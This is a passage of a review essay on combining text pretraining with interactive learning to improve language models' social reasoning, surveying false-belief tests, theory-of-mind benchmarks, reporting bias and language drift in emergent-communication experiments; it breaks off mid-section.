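# Hybrid Training for Social Reasoning: Combining Text Pretraining with Interactive Learning

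## Pretraining, interactive learning and social reasoning

Hybrid training first trains a language model on a very large collection of text, then continues training it through interaction with people or with programs that stand in for people. Researchers have proposed it as a way to improve social reasoning, which means working out what others believe, want and are likely to do, and using that to choose what to say or do. Most current chat systems have gone through some version of both phases, but it is much less clear what kind of interaction, if any, makes a model better at dealing with people.

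### Predicting the next word

The first phase, pretraining, repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in that model's training data.

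Such large collections are usable because the text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label it. Earlier systems typically learned a single task, such as translation, from examples that people had annotated by hand. Keller and Eisenmann write that it was a surprise when models trained only to continue text could handle a vast range of tasks. Some of these tasks are plausibly social. A model that has to predict what a deceived character in a novel does next will predict better if it keeps track of what the character knows and doesn't know. But the model is still learning to imitate, so a clumsy reply is as correct a continuation as a tactful one if somebody wrote it down.

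### Learning from a response

Interactive learning also lets a model learn from the consequences of its actions. Suppose an office meeting has moved from three o'clock to two. Sam, who missed the announcement, asks the office's AI assistant which room the meeting is in.

The situation is all the information the model has: the new time, Sam's absence when it changed, and Sam's question. The model's policy is the rule that gives each possible response a probability in that situation. Suppose the policy gives a 70 per cent chance to a reply with only the room number, and a 20 per cent chance to a reply that adds that the meeting now starts at two. The model gives the short reply. Sam's reaction is to say thanks and arrive an hour late. The reward is a number based on the outcome, here 1 if Sam is present at the start and 0 if not. The update then changes the parameters so that responses with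 higher rewards become more probable in similar situations. Over many episodes, the longer reply keeps receiving a reward of 1 and the short one 0, so the longer reply becomes the more probable of the two.

Learning from rewards is called reinforcement learning. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the same cycle of sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They formally treat every token as an action, so a conversation of many turns can involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the best-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning. The reward usually comes only once per response or turn, so the training signal is sparse relative to the number of actions.

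If a transcript of Sam's exchange contained the short reply, pretraining on it would instead have made that reply more probable, and Sam's late arrival would have been just more text to predict. But a model trained with a reward learns only what the reward measures. If the score had depended on whether Sam said thanks, the short reply would have received full marks.

Reinforcement learning also need not involve a second party. Clay and colleagues point out that in a live dialogue, what happens after the model's turn depends on the human's reply. They limit their own experiments to tasks such as mathematics problems, where the next state is the text so far plus one more token and a checking program can supply the reward.

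### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

The short reply failed because of something Sam believed. The ability to deal with such cases is called theory of mind. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) defines it as attributing beliefs, intents, desires, emotions and knowledge to oneself and others. It includes attributing beliefs one knows to be false. Social reasoning here also covers acting on those attributions.

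Psychologists have tested children for this ability since the early 1980s with a short story. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) retells a version in which Sally and Ann are in a room with a ball, a basket and a box. Sally leaves the ball in the basket and goes out. While she is away, Ann moves the ball to the box.

Asking where the ball really is tests memory and needs no theory of mind, since the ball is simply in the box. Asking where Sally will look for it when she comes back is a first-order question, because it concerns one person's belief about the world. She will look in the basket because she did not see the ball being moved. A second-order question concerns a belief about a belief, such as where Sally thinks Ann will look. The answer is again the basket, because Sally believes the ball is still there and has no reason to suppose that Ann believes otherwise,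 although Ann would go straight to the box. A child or model that always names the ball's present location gets both belief questions wrong. Careful tests also include versions in which Sally stays and watches, because otherwise a child or model could get both questions right by always naming the old location, without reasoning about beliefs.

Gandhi and colleagues break the reasoning into causal steps. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. What Noor sees determines what she believes, and that belief and her wish to make an oat-milk drink determine what she does. A tester can tell the model what Noor saw and ask what she believes. The tester can also ask what she will do, which requires the model to infer her belief unprompted. The hardest question gives the model Noor's action and asks what she must have believed.

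Language models now pass the classic false-belief test, but it is less clear what passing means. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines the internal components of a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as it answers false-belief questions. One group of components tracked whether a representation no longer matched the current state of the world, and a separate group retrieved the answer. The same pattern appeared when the story involved an outdated photograph and no one's beliefs. The model was therefore doing more than repeating a familiar story, but it was not using mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds.

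Failures are just as hard to interpret. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed a standard story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent. The character can now see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5, a model of that period, often answered as though she would still expect chocolate. Other researchers later found that many such errors came from a lack of knowledge about bags and disappeared once the story spelled out what transparency implies.

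### Answering questions and acting on the answers

In all of these tests, the model reads about a situation, whereas Sam's assistant was taking part in one and was never asked what Sam believed. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken. It distinguishes "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent.

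In their demonstration, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted 96.8 per cent of the opponent's moves correctly. If it had acted on those predictions, it would have lost about 0.05 points per round compared with perfect play. It actually lost 0.97, close to the 1 point lost by choosing moves at random. At all three sizes tested, the versions of Llama-2 further trained for chat predicted slightly worse but played slightly better. One would hope for better play from a second phase of training, but the differences in play were small and their error margins overlap.

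The same discrepancy, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses as the "knowing-doing gap", appears in newer models too. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories, such as one in which a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips and Mary carries it to the cashier. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5 was right 98.5 per cent of the time about whether a character like Mary knew of the problem, but 64.4 per cent of the time about what she would do next and 40.0 per cent about whether her action was reasonable, where guessing would score 50. The last two questions are still about a story, but they require the model to use a belief that no one has mentioned. Reminding a model of its own earlier answer helped a great deal in some cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on predicting behaviour, so it could make the necessary inference but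 had not applied it without the reminder.

Models do not always answer better than they act. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Ann story by giving the model a goal, such as making Sally hold a false belief about where an object is. The model has to achieve it by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. Each task also had a question version with the same structure. Of 440 false-belief tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 356 as questions and only 160 as actions. GPT-5 passed 338 as questions and 350 as actions, and did better than the human participants at acting. Even for GPT-5, passing one version of a task was not closely tied to passing the other, with 62 tasks passed only as questions and 74 only as actions.

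*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a harder test, placed several agents in a simulated household where each had private information and could send few messages. On the hard half of the tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, though the models correctly answered an average of 45.0 per cent of questions about their partners' knowledge. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the first measure requires three successes in a row while the second is an ordinary average. The hard half also concentrates on the kinds of task that current models fail. On the standard half, Gemini-Pro completed 39.2 per cent of tasks on average and correctly answered 27.5 per cent of the questions. Still, when the researchers examined a sample of failures, they traced 93 per cent to breakdowns in coordination, such as withholding information that a partner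 needed, as in the short reply to Sam.

A training method may therefore raise a model's scores on story questions without doing much for its behaviour towards a partner, or improve that behaviour without raising the scores. A claim that hybrid training improves either one needs evidence from tests of that one.

### The proposal of 2022 and the assistants of today

Sap and colleagues found that GPT-3 was weak on social questions and attributed this partly to text that doesn't show how a listener responded. At the end of their paper, they suggested that future work might create generalizable models with theory of mind through "hybrid approaches that combine pretraining with interactive learning". These approaches would take models trained on static text, meaning documents written for a general audience, and update them using supervision from either humans or "proxies for human behavior or social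 environments" based on broad-coverage language models.

They did not test this suggestion, which came after others, including training on text that spells out people's intentions and designing models around the people in a story. They had also just warned that what a model can learn about minds from interactive simulations is often specific to the task, such as describing objects in an image to a partner, and that models trained in simulations often struggle to generalise beyond them. Pretraining might supply the breadth that a simulation lacks, but a proxy for human behaviour is itself a simulation, so the warning also applies to that half of the proposal.

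On one of their two tests, they also tried a basic hybrid, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, and got results similar to GPT-3's. Since then the combination has become standard. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and in its training summary it lists ChatGPT users' conversations among the sources of data, subject to their privacy settings. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes pretraining followed by further training, and says that it engages crowd workers to help improve its models, for example by selecting the responses they prefer.

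Little of this has to resemble the exchange with Sam. OpenAI's summary does not specify how the conversations are used in training, and a model that only imitates old conversations is doing more of what it did in pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, which alternates imitation with reinforcement learning. The model imitates a small set of worked examples, goes through a large round of rewards for reasoning, imitates its own best outputs, and is then rewarded again. Much of the reward in such recipes comes from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, which don't require the model to consider anyone's beliefs. Combining text with reward is now routine, but it is still unclear which interactions and rewards teach a model to tell Sam about the new time.

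## What written text leaves out

Sap and colleagues proposed adding interaction because they doubted that ordinary pretraining text could teach a model much about people. They describe most of that text as news articles, books and encyclopedia entries, which a stranger can follow without knowing the author. Everyday talk is more often about relationships and personal experience, and the speakers can see each other's reactions. They gave four reasons why a model might learn social reasoning poorly from such text, drawing on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. They offered these reasons as speculation and did not test them by training models on different kinds of text.

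### Things too obvious to write down

People seldom write down what their readers already know, and researchers call the resulting gaps reporting bias. A writer may mention that a woman left the room but will rarely add that she could no longer see what happened there. If nobody writes down the facts that connect seeing with knowing, a model trained on text may never learn them.

GPT-3.5's error about the transparent popcorn bag gives this argument some support. Gandhi and colleagues found that GPT-4 made fewer errors on such stories when they added a sentence saying that the character could see through the object. Writers rarely include such a sentence because few readers need it. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the errors to a failure to understand transparent objects, not to faulty reasoning about belief. Reporting bias could well produce this pattern, in which a model makes errors about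 a character's beliefs because it lacks a mundane physical fact.

Some texts do explain what most writing leaves out. Children's books and detective stories explain who could see what, and some texts spell out social rules, such as the "Social Stories" that help autistic people with everyday situations. These explanations are rare, but they add up over trillions of tokens. Reporting bias is therefore a good reason to expect that models will need a great deal of text and will have odd gaps, but a weaker reason to think that they can't learn social reasoning at all.

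### The words a speaker did not choose

If someone asks where Taylor lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the U.S.," most people would conclude that the speaker either doesn't know the city or doesn't want to name it. They infer this from the more specific answer that the speaker didn't give. Sap and colleagues argue that text records the words a speaker chose but gives no direct access to the intention behind them or to the words the speaker passed over.

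Bayes' rule shows how the inference works. Imagine 100 speakers, of whom 20 don't know the city and always give the vague answer. Of the 80 who do know, 10 per cent give it too, perhaps to protect Taylor's privacy. That makes 20 + 8 = 28 vague answers, and 20 of them come from people who don't know:

P(doesn't know | vague answer) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 71 per cent

Hearing the vague answer raises the chance that the speaker does not know the city from 20 to 71 per cent. The result depends heavily on how often people who know the city keep it to themselves. If a stranger were asking and half of those who knew the city withheld it, the chance would be 0.2 / 0.6, or 33 per cent.

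Ordinary pretraining teaches a model part of this, namely that people usually answer this question with the name of a city. In that sense the data includes the alternatives. But bare transcripts don't show which speakers knew the city. Suppose a million transcripts contain only the question and an answer, and 28 per cent of the answers are vague. They fit the example above, but they would fit equally well if everybody knew the city and 28 per cent were discreet, in which case a vague answer would never be a sign of ignorance. They would also fit if 28 per cent didn't know and nobody was discreet, in which case a vague answer would always be a sign of ignorance. Another million transcripts of the same sort wouldn't show which of these explanations is right.

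Real text sometimes explains why a speaker was vague. Some speakers add that they never asked which city it was. A novelist may explain that Taylor's brother knew the address but wouldn't give it to a man he had just met. From enough such passages, a model can learn how often vagueness goes with ignorance, and in which circumstances, provided that the explained cases resemble the unexplained ones. They may not, since a writer has more reason to mention a secret than an ordinary gap in someone's knowledge. A model can therefore learn from text to infer why someone is being vague, but it may learn the wrong probabilities.

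Interaction only partly solves this problem. An assistant that hears a vague answer about a location can ask for the city, which a reader of old transcripts can't do. But a discreet speaker may falsely claim not to know, and the assistant will then wrongly conclude that the speaker was vague out of ignorance.

### Effects on the listener

In conversation, a speaker can tell at once from a puzzled look or a mistaken response that something was unclear. Books and articles don't include their readers' reactions, so a model learns from clear and confusing texts, in Sap and colleagues' words, "as if they were all equally understandable by readers".

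This is the most open to objection of the four arguments, because much text consists of people replying to one another. Plays, interviews, court records and online forums are full of questions, misunderstandings and corrections. The Pile, a public collection of training text from 2020 that Sap and colleagues cite when they describe static text, includes film subtitles, a company's emails and the logs of a technical chat channel. A model will predict the next line of a support chat better if it can detect that the last instruction confused the customer. Sap and colleagues list dialogue as a possible remedy, though they doubt that enough socially rich text exists, or that anyone could afford to create it at the scale pretraining requires.

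Even so, the replies in a transcript are responses to somebody else. A model can learn from them how customers react to technicians, but not which of its own habits mislead people. Many effects also go unrecorded. The exchange between Sam and the office assistant ended with thanks, and a transcript of it would not show that Sam walked into the meeting an hour late.

### Minor characters

The last argument starts from Centering Theory, an account of how a text keeps attention on one person or thing at a time. Writers describe what the main character wants and feels, and may only mention the others. A model trained on such text could learn less about bystanders.

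GPT-3's answers to SocialIQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, fit this idea. The model scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher on questions about the person at the centre of a situation than on questions about others. In one item, Aubrey makes extra money by babysitting Tracey's kids for the summer, and GPT-3 was asked what Tracey will want to do next. It chose saving up for a vacation, which Aubrey might want, over letting Aubrey know they are appreciated.

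A simpler explanation, though, is that questions about a character the story barely describes may be harder for anybody. Only human scores broken down in the same way could rule that out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OpenToM*, wrote stories with two protagonists, one who moves an object and one who may or may not notice. The models they tested were still sensitive to which role a character played. This suggests that models do treat characters unevenly, but it doesn't show that the protagonists of pretraining text are the cause.

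### What GPT-3 got wrong

The original evidence is now dated. Each SocialIQa question has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33 per cent. The best GPT-3 set-up scored 55 per cent, more than 30 points below people. ToMi consists of rule-generated stories like that of Sally and Ann, followed by questions with two possible answers. GPT-3 correctly answered 90 to 100 per cent of the factual questions, such as where an object really was, but only 55 to 60 per cent of those about what a character believed. When the prompt included four worked examples, it seemed to default to the object's latest location, which is the right answer only if the character saw the move.

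Gandhi and colleagues criticize both tests, SocialIQa for ambiguous questions and ToMi for unclear descriptions of who can see what. One SocialIQa item says that Lee tried to remain calm when nobody answered the phone call, and asks what Lee needed to do before this. The official answer is "pick up the phone", but Lee could just as well have sent a text first. Gandhi and colleagues also suspect that ToMi's stories strain memory, though GPT-3's high factual scores make that objection less convincing.

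Sap and colleagues concluded that making models larger was probably not the most effective route to social intelligence, but their paper contains some evidence against this. PaLM, a much larger Google model from the same year that had also learned only from text, scored 73 per cent on SocialIQa. Models trained on SocialIQa's own practice questions scored 83 per cent, again without any interaction. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a small Llama-2 model on their stories. It scored 0.978 out of 1 on whether a character thinks an object is still in its original place, while GPT-4-Turbo, without such training, scored 0.643. These models may have learned more about the format of a test than about people. But the results suggest that GPT-3's trouble came at least partly from having too little text of the right kind, which is a separate problem from lacking a listener.

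### Learning from people and learning from recordings

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend by them, so a system trained only on words cannot learn it. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but cannot help when the other asks how to fend off a bear. In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that language learning also needs perception, physical action and, finally, social interaction.

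Test scores do little to settle a claim about meaning. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition can grant that a model answers every question about Sally correctly and still deny that it understands the answers. Sap and colleagues asked only whether models could answer questions about people's emotions and mental states, which made their claim easier to refute.

Child development seems to offer more direct evidence for interaction. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) exposed nine-month-old American infants to Mandarin over 12 sessions. Infants who played with a live speaker learned to distinguish two Mandarin consonants that infants hearing only English tend to confuse. Other infants who saw or heard recordings of the same speakers presenting the same material showed no measurable learning.

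The study concerns the sounds of a language, not beliefs or intentions. A live speaker may also hold an infant's attention better than a screen does, and language models don't have that problem during pretraining. The result makes it plausible that human learning depends on a responsive partner, but it provides little evidence about whether a very different learner, with far more text, needs one.

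Studies of belief reasoning in children don't clearly favour either side. Theory of mind and language develop at similar ages, and researchers disagree about which leads to which. Some have found signs of theory of mind in infants who don't yet speak, which would mean it doesn't come entirely from language. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) point to research suggesting that exposure to language improves children's reasoning about beliefs, though not all of it establishes cause and effect. They also note that language models read orders of magnitude more words than a person meets in a lifetime. If people still do better, something besides the quantity of language must help them. Trott and colleagues mention physical experience, social interaction and innate constraints as candidates, but don't choose among them.

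### Later models passed the tests

Within months of Sap and colleagues' paper, newer models did much better. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski found that text-davinci-003, a successor to GPT-3, solved 93 per cent of false-belief tasks, a result he compared to that of a nine-year-old child. The version of the study he published in 2024 credited a model with a task only if it answered eight matched stories correctly, including ones in which the character's belief was true. Under this stricter scoring, text-davinci-003 solved 20 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-olds.

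James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did poorly at spotting a faux pas, a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know a relevant fact. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could work out that the speaker didn't know, but tended not to state this as a firm conclusion.

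Further evidence comes from the internal activity of two fairly small models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave the models false-belief stories and trained simple classifiers on that activity. The classifiers could recover both what the protagonist believed and what was actually true in the story, so the models represented the two separately.

This is a strong case for training on text. Predicting what people write often requires keeping track of what they know, and fiction and dialogue give models plenty of practice at this. On this view, GPT-3 was too small or was trained on too little text, and Sap and colleagues mistook the weakness of an early model for a limit of text training.

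### Small changes to the stories

Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 that a model may have learned the story of Sally and Ann without learning much about minds. The transparent bag was one of several small alterations that changed the correct answer. In others, the character couldn't read the label, had heard from a trusted friend what was inside, or had filled the bag and written the label herself. Text-davinci-003 kept giving the answer that fitted the original story. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, since a person who understood the original would be unlikely to get the altered versions wrong. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested more models on more tasks and found some ability, but also a reliance on shallow cues.

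The familiar stories and their answers are all over the internet, so models may well be answering from memory. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) used a program to generate new stories about people moving between rooms. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100 per cent on the standard Sally-Anne plot. On random stories of the same length, only five events, GPT-4 scored 75 per cent and R1 scored 87 per cent.

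As the transparent objects showed, a model can get an altered story wrong without misjudging anyone's beliefs. Getachew and Saparov found that GPT-4's most common mistake in longer stories was refusing to answer because there wasn't enough information. R1 often ran out of room while reconstructing the plot. Both are failures, but neither involves assuming that everyone knows what the reader knows.

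### Where the models of 2025 and 2026 stand

Recent models score at or near the maximum on the standard theory of mind stories, so these tests can measure little further progress. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 all earned full marks on first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests. In *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered 99 per cent of a set of first-order questions from Gandhi and colleagues' benchmark when told to think step by step.

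Small alterations to the stories also lower scores much less than they used to. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, in case the originals were in the training data. In five of the seven alterations they scored, Claude earned full marks when it could reason before answering, and 70 per cent when it couldn't. In one story, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without the reasoning step, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held Nike shoes, but it changed its answer when asked why.

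Every model failed the other two alterations, except that GPT-5 got half marks on one of them. In the harder one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room. The intended answer is that he will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain sight. Claude classified the story as "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and chose the chest, which looks like the habit Ullman described. But the story also states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and some human readers might choose the chest too. De Haan and colleagues argue that this change isn't trivial, since it requires picturing the scene. Without people's answers for comparison, it is hard to judge how badly the models did.

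Models still have trouble with longer stories and more deeply nested beliefs. On Hi-ToM, which includes questions as nested as what Anne thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev thinks, GPT-5.4 scored 78 per cent with step-by-step prompting, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 92. Getachew and Saparov found that GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 9 percentage points on second-order questions about stories of 100 events, despite the two years between the models. Every model they compared did worse on the second-order questions than on matched questions about where people had gone, which didn't mention beliefs.

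Lei and colleagues' remedy for Hi-ToM gives a clue to what is missing. Their procedure has the model write out the state of the world after each event, remove whatever the first person in the question could not have observed, and carry that person's earlier beliefs forward through the gaps. The model then does the same for the next person within this reduced version of events, and so on, until the question is only about where something is. GPT-5.4 answered all 400 questions correctly this way without retraining, so it already had the facts and inferences it needed but had trouble organising them. One would not expect this if the information had been absent from its training.

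Models differ widely on tests that require them to use their conclusions. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested 28 models on a problem much like Sam's, in which a player should tell a teammate what a container holds if the teammate has missed a change, and otherwise keep quiet. The best models scored nearly perfectly when they reasoned first. Without that step, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance.

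*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a nurse and the other a pilot, and the words are "syringe", "cockpit", "uniform" and "house". If each knows the other's job, both should pick "uniform", which suits both jobs. If only the nurse knows both jobs, the nurse should pick "cockpit", since the pilot has no reason to think of anything else. If neither knows the other's job, both should ignore their own and pick the common word "house".

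Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly in the first two situations. When just one player knew both jobs, most of the other 13 models made the right match only 20 to 30 per cent of the time, often because that player did not account for how little the other knew. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to reflect on what its partner knew. The researchers work at Google and used the same Gemini model to write the scenarios, which may have helped it, and it was the only model of its size in the study. But its success in the first two situations is consistent with Slater and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 was better than people at creating beliefs through action. GPT-5 was also less consistent than people when the setting changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding reception.

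The best current models pass the old tests and most slightly altered versions of them. They are still less reliable when a story is long, when beliefs are nested, or when the model has to set aside its own knowledge without a reminder.

### Why a pass does not settle the argument

These successes don't show that text alone was enough, because the models were trained on more than text. OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback when Kosinski tested it, and did the same with GPT-4. GPT-5, Claude and R1 went through further rounds of reward-based training. A high score from such a model reflects pretraining and later training together, not how much each contributed. The later training might have taught the model something about people, or it might equally have taught it to read questions carefully and use what it had already learned from text.

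De Haan and colleagues prefer the second explanation for models that learn to reason through reward, because they think the training makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach. But their main comparison was between Claude with and without its reasoning step, and both versions had received the later training.

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) was a careful early attempt to isolate what a model learns from text. It reported that GPT-3 was right about 74.5 per cent of the time on new false-belief stories, compared with 82.7 per cent for people, and concluded that exposure to language could in principle account for some of the human ability. But the study used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored highly, so its score cannot be attributed to text pretraining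 alone.

Trott and colleagues repeated the study with 41 open models, this time including many base versions, which had only been pretrained. Each of the 192 passages ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John looks for the book in the ...". The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the place where John had left the book and the place where it was now. A model that tracks what John knows should favour the old place if he was away when the book was moved, and the new place if he was there.

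In 14 of the 41 models, what the character knew reliably affected how the model completed the sentence. The best reached 74.5 per cent accuracy, the same as GPT-3 four years earlier. Among them were the base version of OLMo 2 13B and versions with instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Average accuracy across all models was 56.4 per cent, barely above guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning made no reliable difference. Text alone can therefore produce some sensitivity to other people's beliefs. However, the models were small by current standards, and completing a sentence may not show what a tuned model can do when asked a question.

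Text seems to teach models well how words like "thinks" are used. People and models were both more likely to choose the book's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the book being moved. Writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false, and a model can learn this from the contexts in which the word appears. The effect of the wording in people was in the middle of the range for models, but the effect of what John had seen was larger in people than in any model.

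A larger-scale comparison could use DeepSeek-R1 and its base model, which is public. De Haan and colleagues suggest testing both, with several attempts at each question. If the base model sometimes finds the right answer and R1 nearly always does, the later training has mainly made the model more reliable. If the base model never finds it, pretraining on text was not enough to produce the answer.

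## Why interaction needs a pretrained model

If written text leaves out the listener, one alternative is to train programs through interaction alone. Researchers tried this many times in the 2010s. Two programs would start with no language, talk to each other about a shared task, and learn from whether they succeeded. The programs often became very good at the tasks, but people couldn't understand their messages.

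### Private codes

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) studied two agents that had to exchange information about an object. The agents earned nearly perfect rewards with most of the languages they invented. But people couldn't interpret these languages, which lacked reusable parts that combine to form meanings, as "blue" and "triangle" do in "blue triangle". The languages became more like human language only as the researchers restricted how the agents could communicate.

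This is to be expected from the reward. With ten objects and ten words, there are 3,628,800 ways to give each object its own word, and all of them earn the maximum reward. English is one of these codes, and nothing in the game favours it over the others.

### Learning to bargain without losing English

An obvious remedy is to teach the agents human language first. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Both saw the same items, but each had private values for them, adding up to 10 points. If they failed to agree, neither got any points.

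The researchers first trained a small network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then had it practise against another copy of itself, with the points it won as the reward. When they updated both copies, the messages diverged from human language, so they kept the partner fixed. They also trained the network on the human dialogues for one update after every four reward updates.

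The resulting model beat the frozen imitation model, averaging 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.3 points, slightly less than the imitation model's 4.7. It scored slightly more in the deals it closed (6.4 points against 6.2) but closed fewer (67 per cent against 77). The model could still write English, but some of what it had learned applied only to the partner it had trained with. The reward-trained models tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the compliant training partner, but people often preferred no deal to giving in.

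### Describing pictures to a stranger

Sap and colleagues based their proposal for hybrid training partly on an experiment in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020). A speaker saw two cartoon scenes and had to describe one so that a listener could pick it out. In most versions, the speaker first learned English from human-written captions of such scenes, then learned from reward. During training, the listener was another program, which learned alongside the speaker. The researchers then tested the speakers' messages on people. The results below are for pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

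| How the speaker learned | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions, then reward only for choosing among captions | 83% | 86% |

The speaker trained only on reward did best with its partner, but people could only guess what it meant. Training the speaker on captions first made it much easier for people to understand, but further reward training then made it harder to understand again. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving its probabilities away from those of the starting model, recovered less than half of the loss.

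The best speaker in the table drew 20 captions from the caption model, which stayed fixed, and the reward trained only a separate component that chose which one to send. This component estimated which scene a listener would pick after reading each caption, so it added a small piece of social reasoning to an existing knowledge of English. The method depends on one of the 20 captions being suitable, and Lazaridou and colleagues warned that it would work poorly with a general language model whose samples might not fit the situation.

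They also distinguished three kinds of language drift. In structural drift the grammar breaks down, as in "it is camping camping". In semantic drift words change their meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift the partner takes a sentence to mean something a person would not. This is harder to notice because the sentence is still fluent and true. For example, one speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. Its partner still chose the right scene, perhaps because the pair had come to use the sentence only for yellow hats.

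To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene, so its English was always correct. When the reward trained only the choice of caption, the partner succeeded 88 per cent of the time and people succeeded 92 per cent of the time. When it also trained the parts of both agents that processed the images, the partner's success rate rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88. Good English before and after training therefore doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model.

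### Text first or self-play first

In two games, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that agents did best when they learned from all the human examples before any self-play, rather than inventing a language through self-play and learning the English words for it later (*On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*). In one game, a speaker described an object with six properties and a listener reconstructed it. In the other, the listener used an English description to pick one of ten images.

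A very simple version of the first game, with ten kinds of object and ten words, helps explain this. Suppose the agents learn the correct words for four of the objects before starting self-play. Those words already work, so the agents only have to find uses for the other six. If they start with self-play instead, they invent a complete code in which, say, the first word means "circle" and the second means "square". If they are then taught that the first word means "square", both words mean "square" and no word means "circle", so the corrected language no longer solves the task.

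Switching once from human examples to self-play still wasn't enough in the image game. Alternating between the two worked much better. Each round of self-play tended to lower the agents' performance in English, and the next round of human examples more than made up for the loss. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training act as constraints, since many languages fit a limited set of examples and many work for solving the game, but far fewer do both. They did not study models pretrained on large collections of general text. Such models start out much better at English, but training them with a reward that doesn't depend on English can still make their language drift away from it.

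### Learning from a copy of itself

Going back to human examples has a drawback if they are few or only loosely related to the task. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) sought a method that uses them only at the start. They tested it on a translation game in which one agent translated French into English and a second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, so the agents could turn the English into a code.

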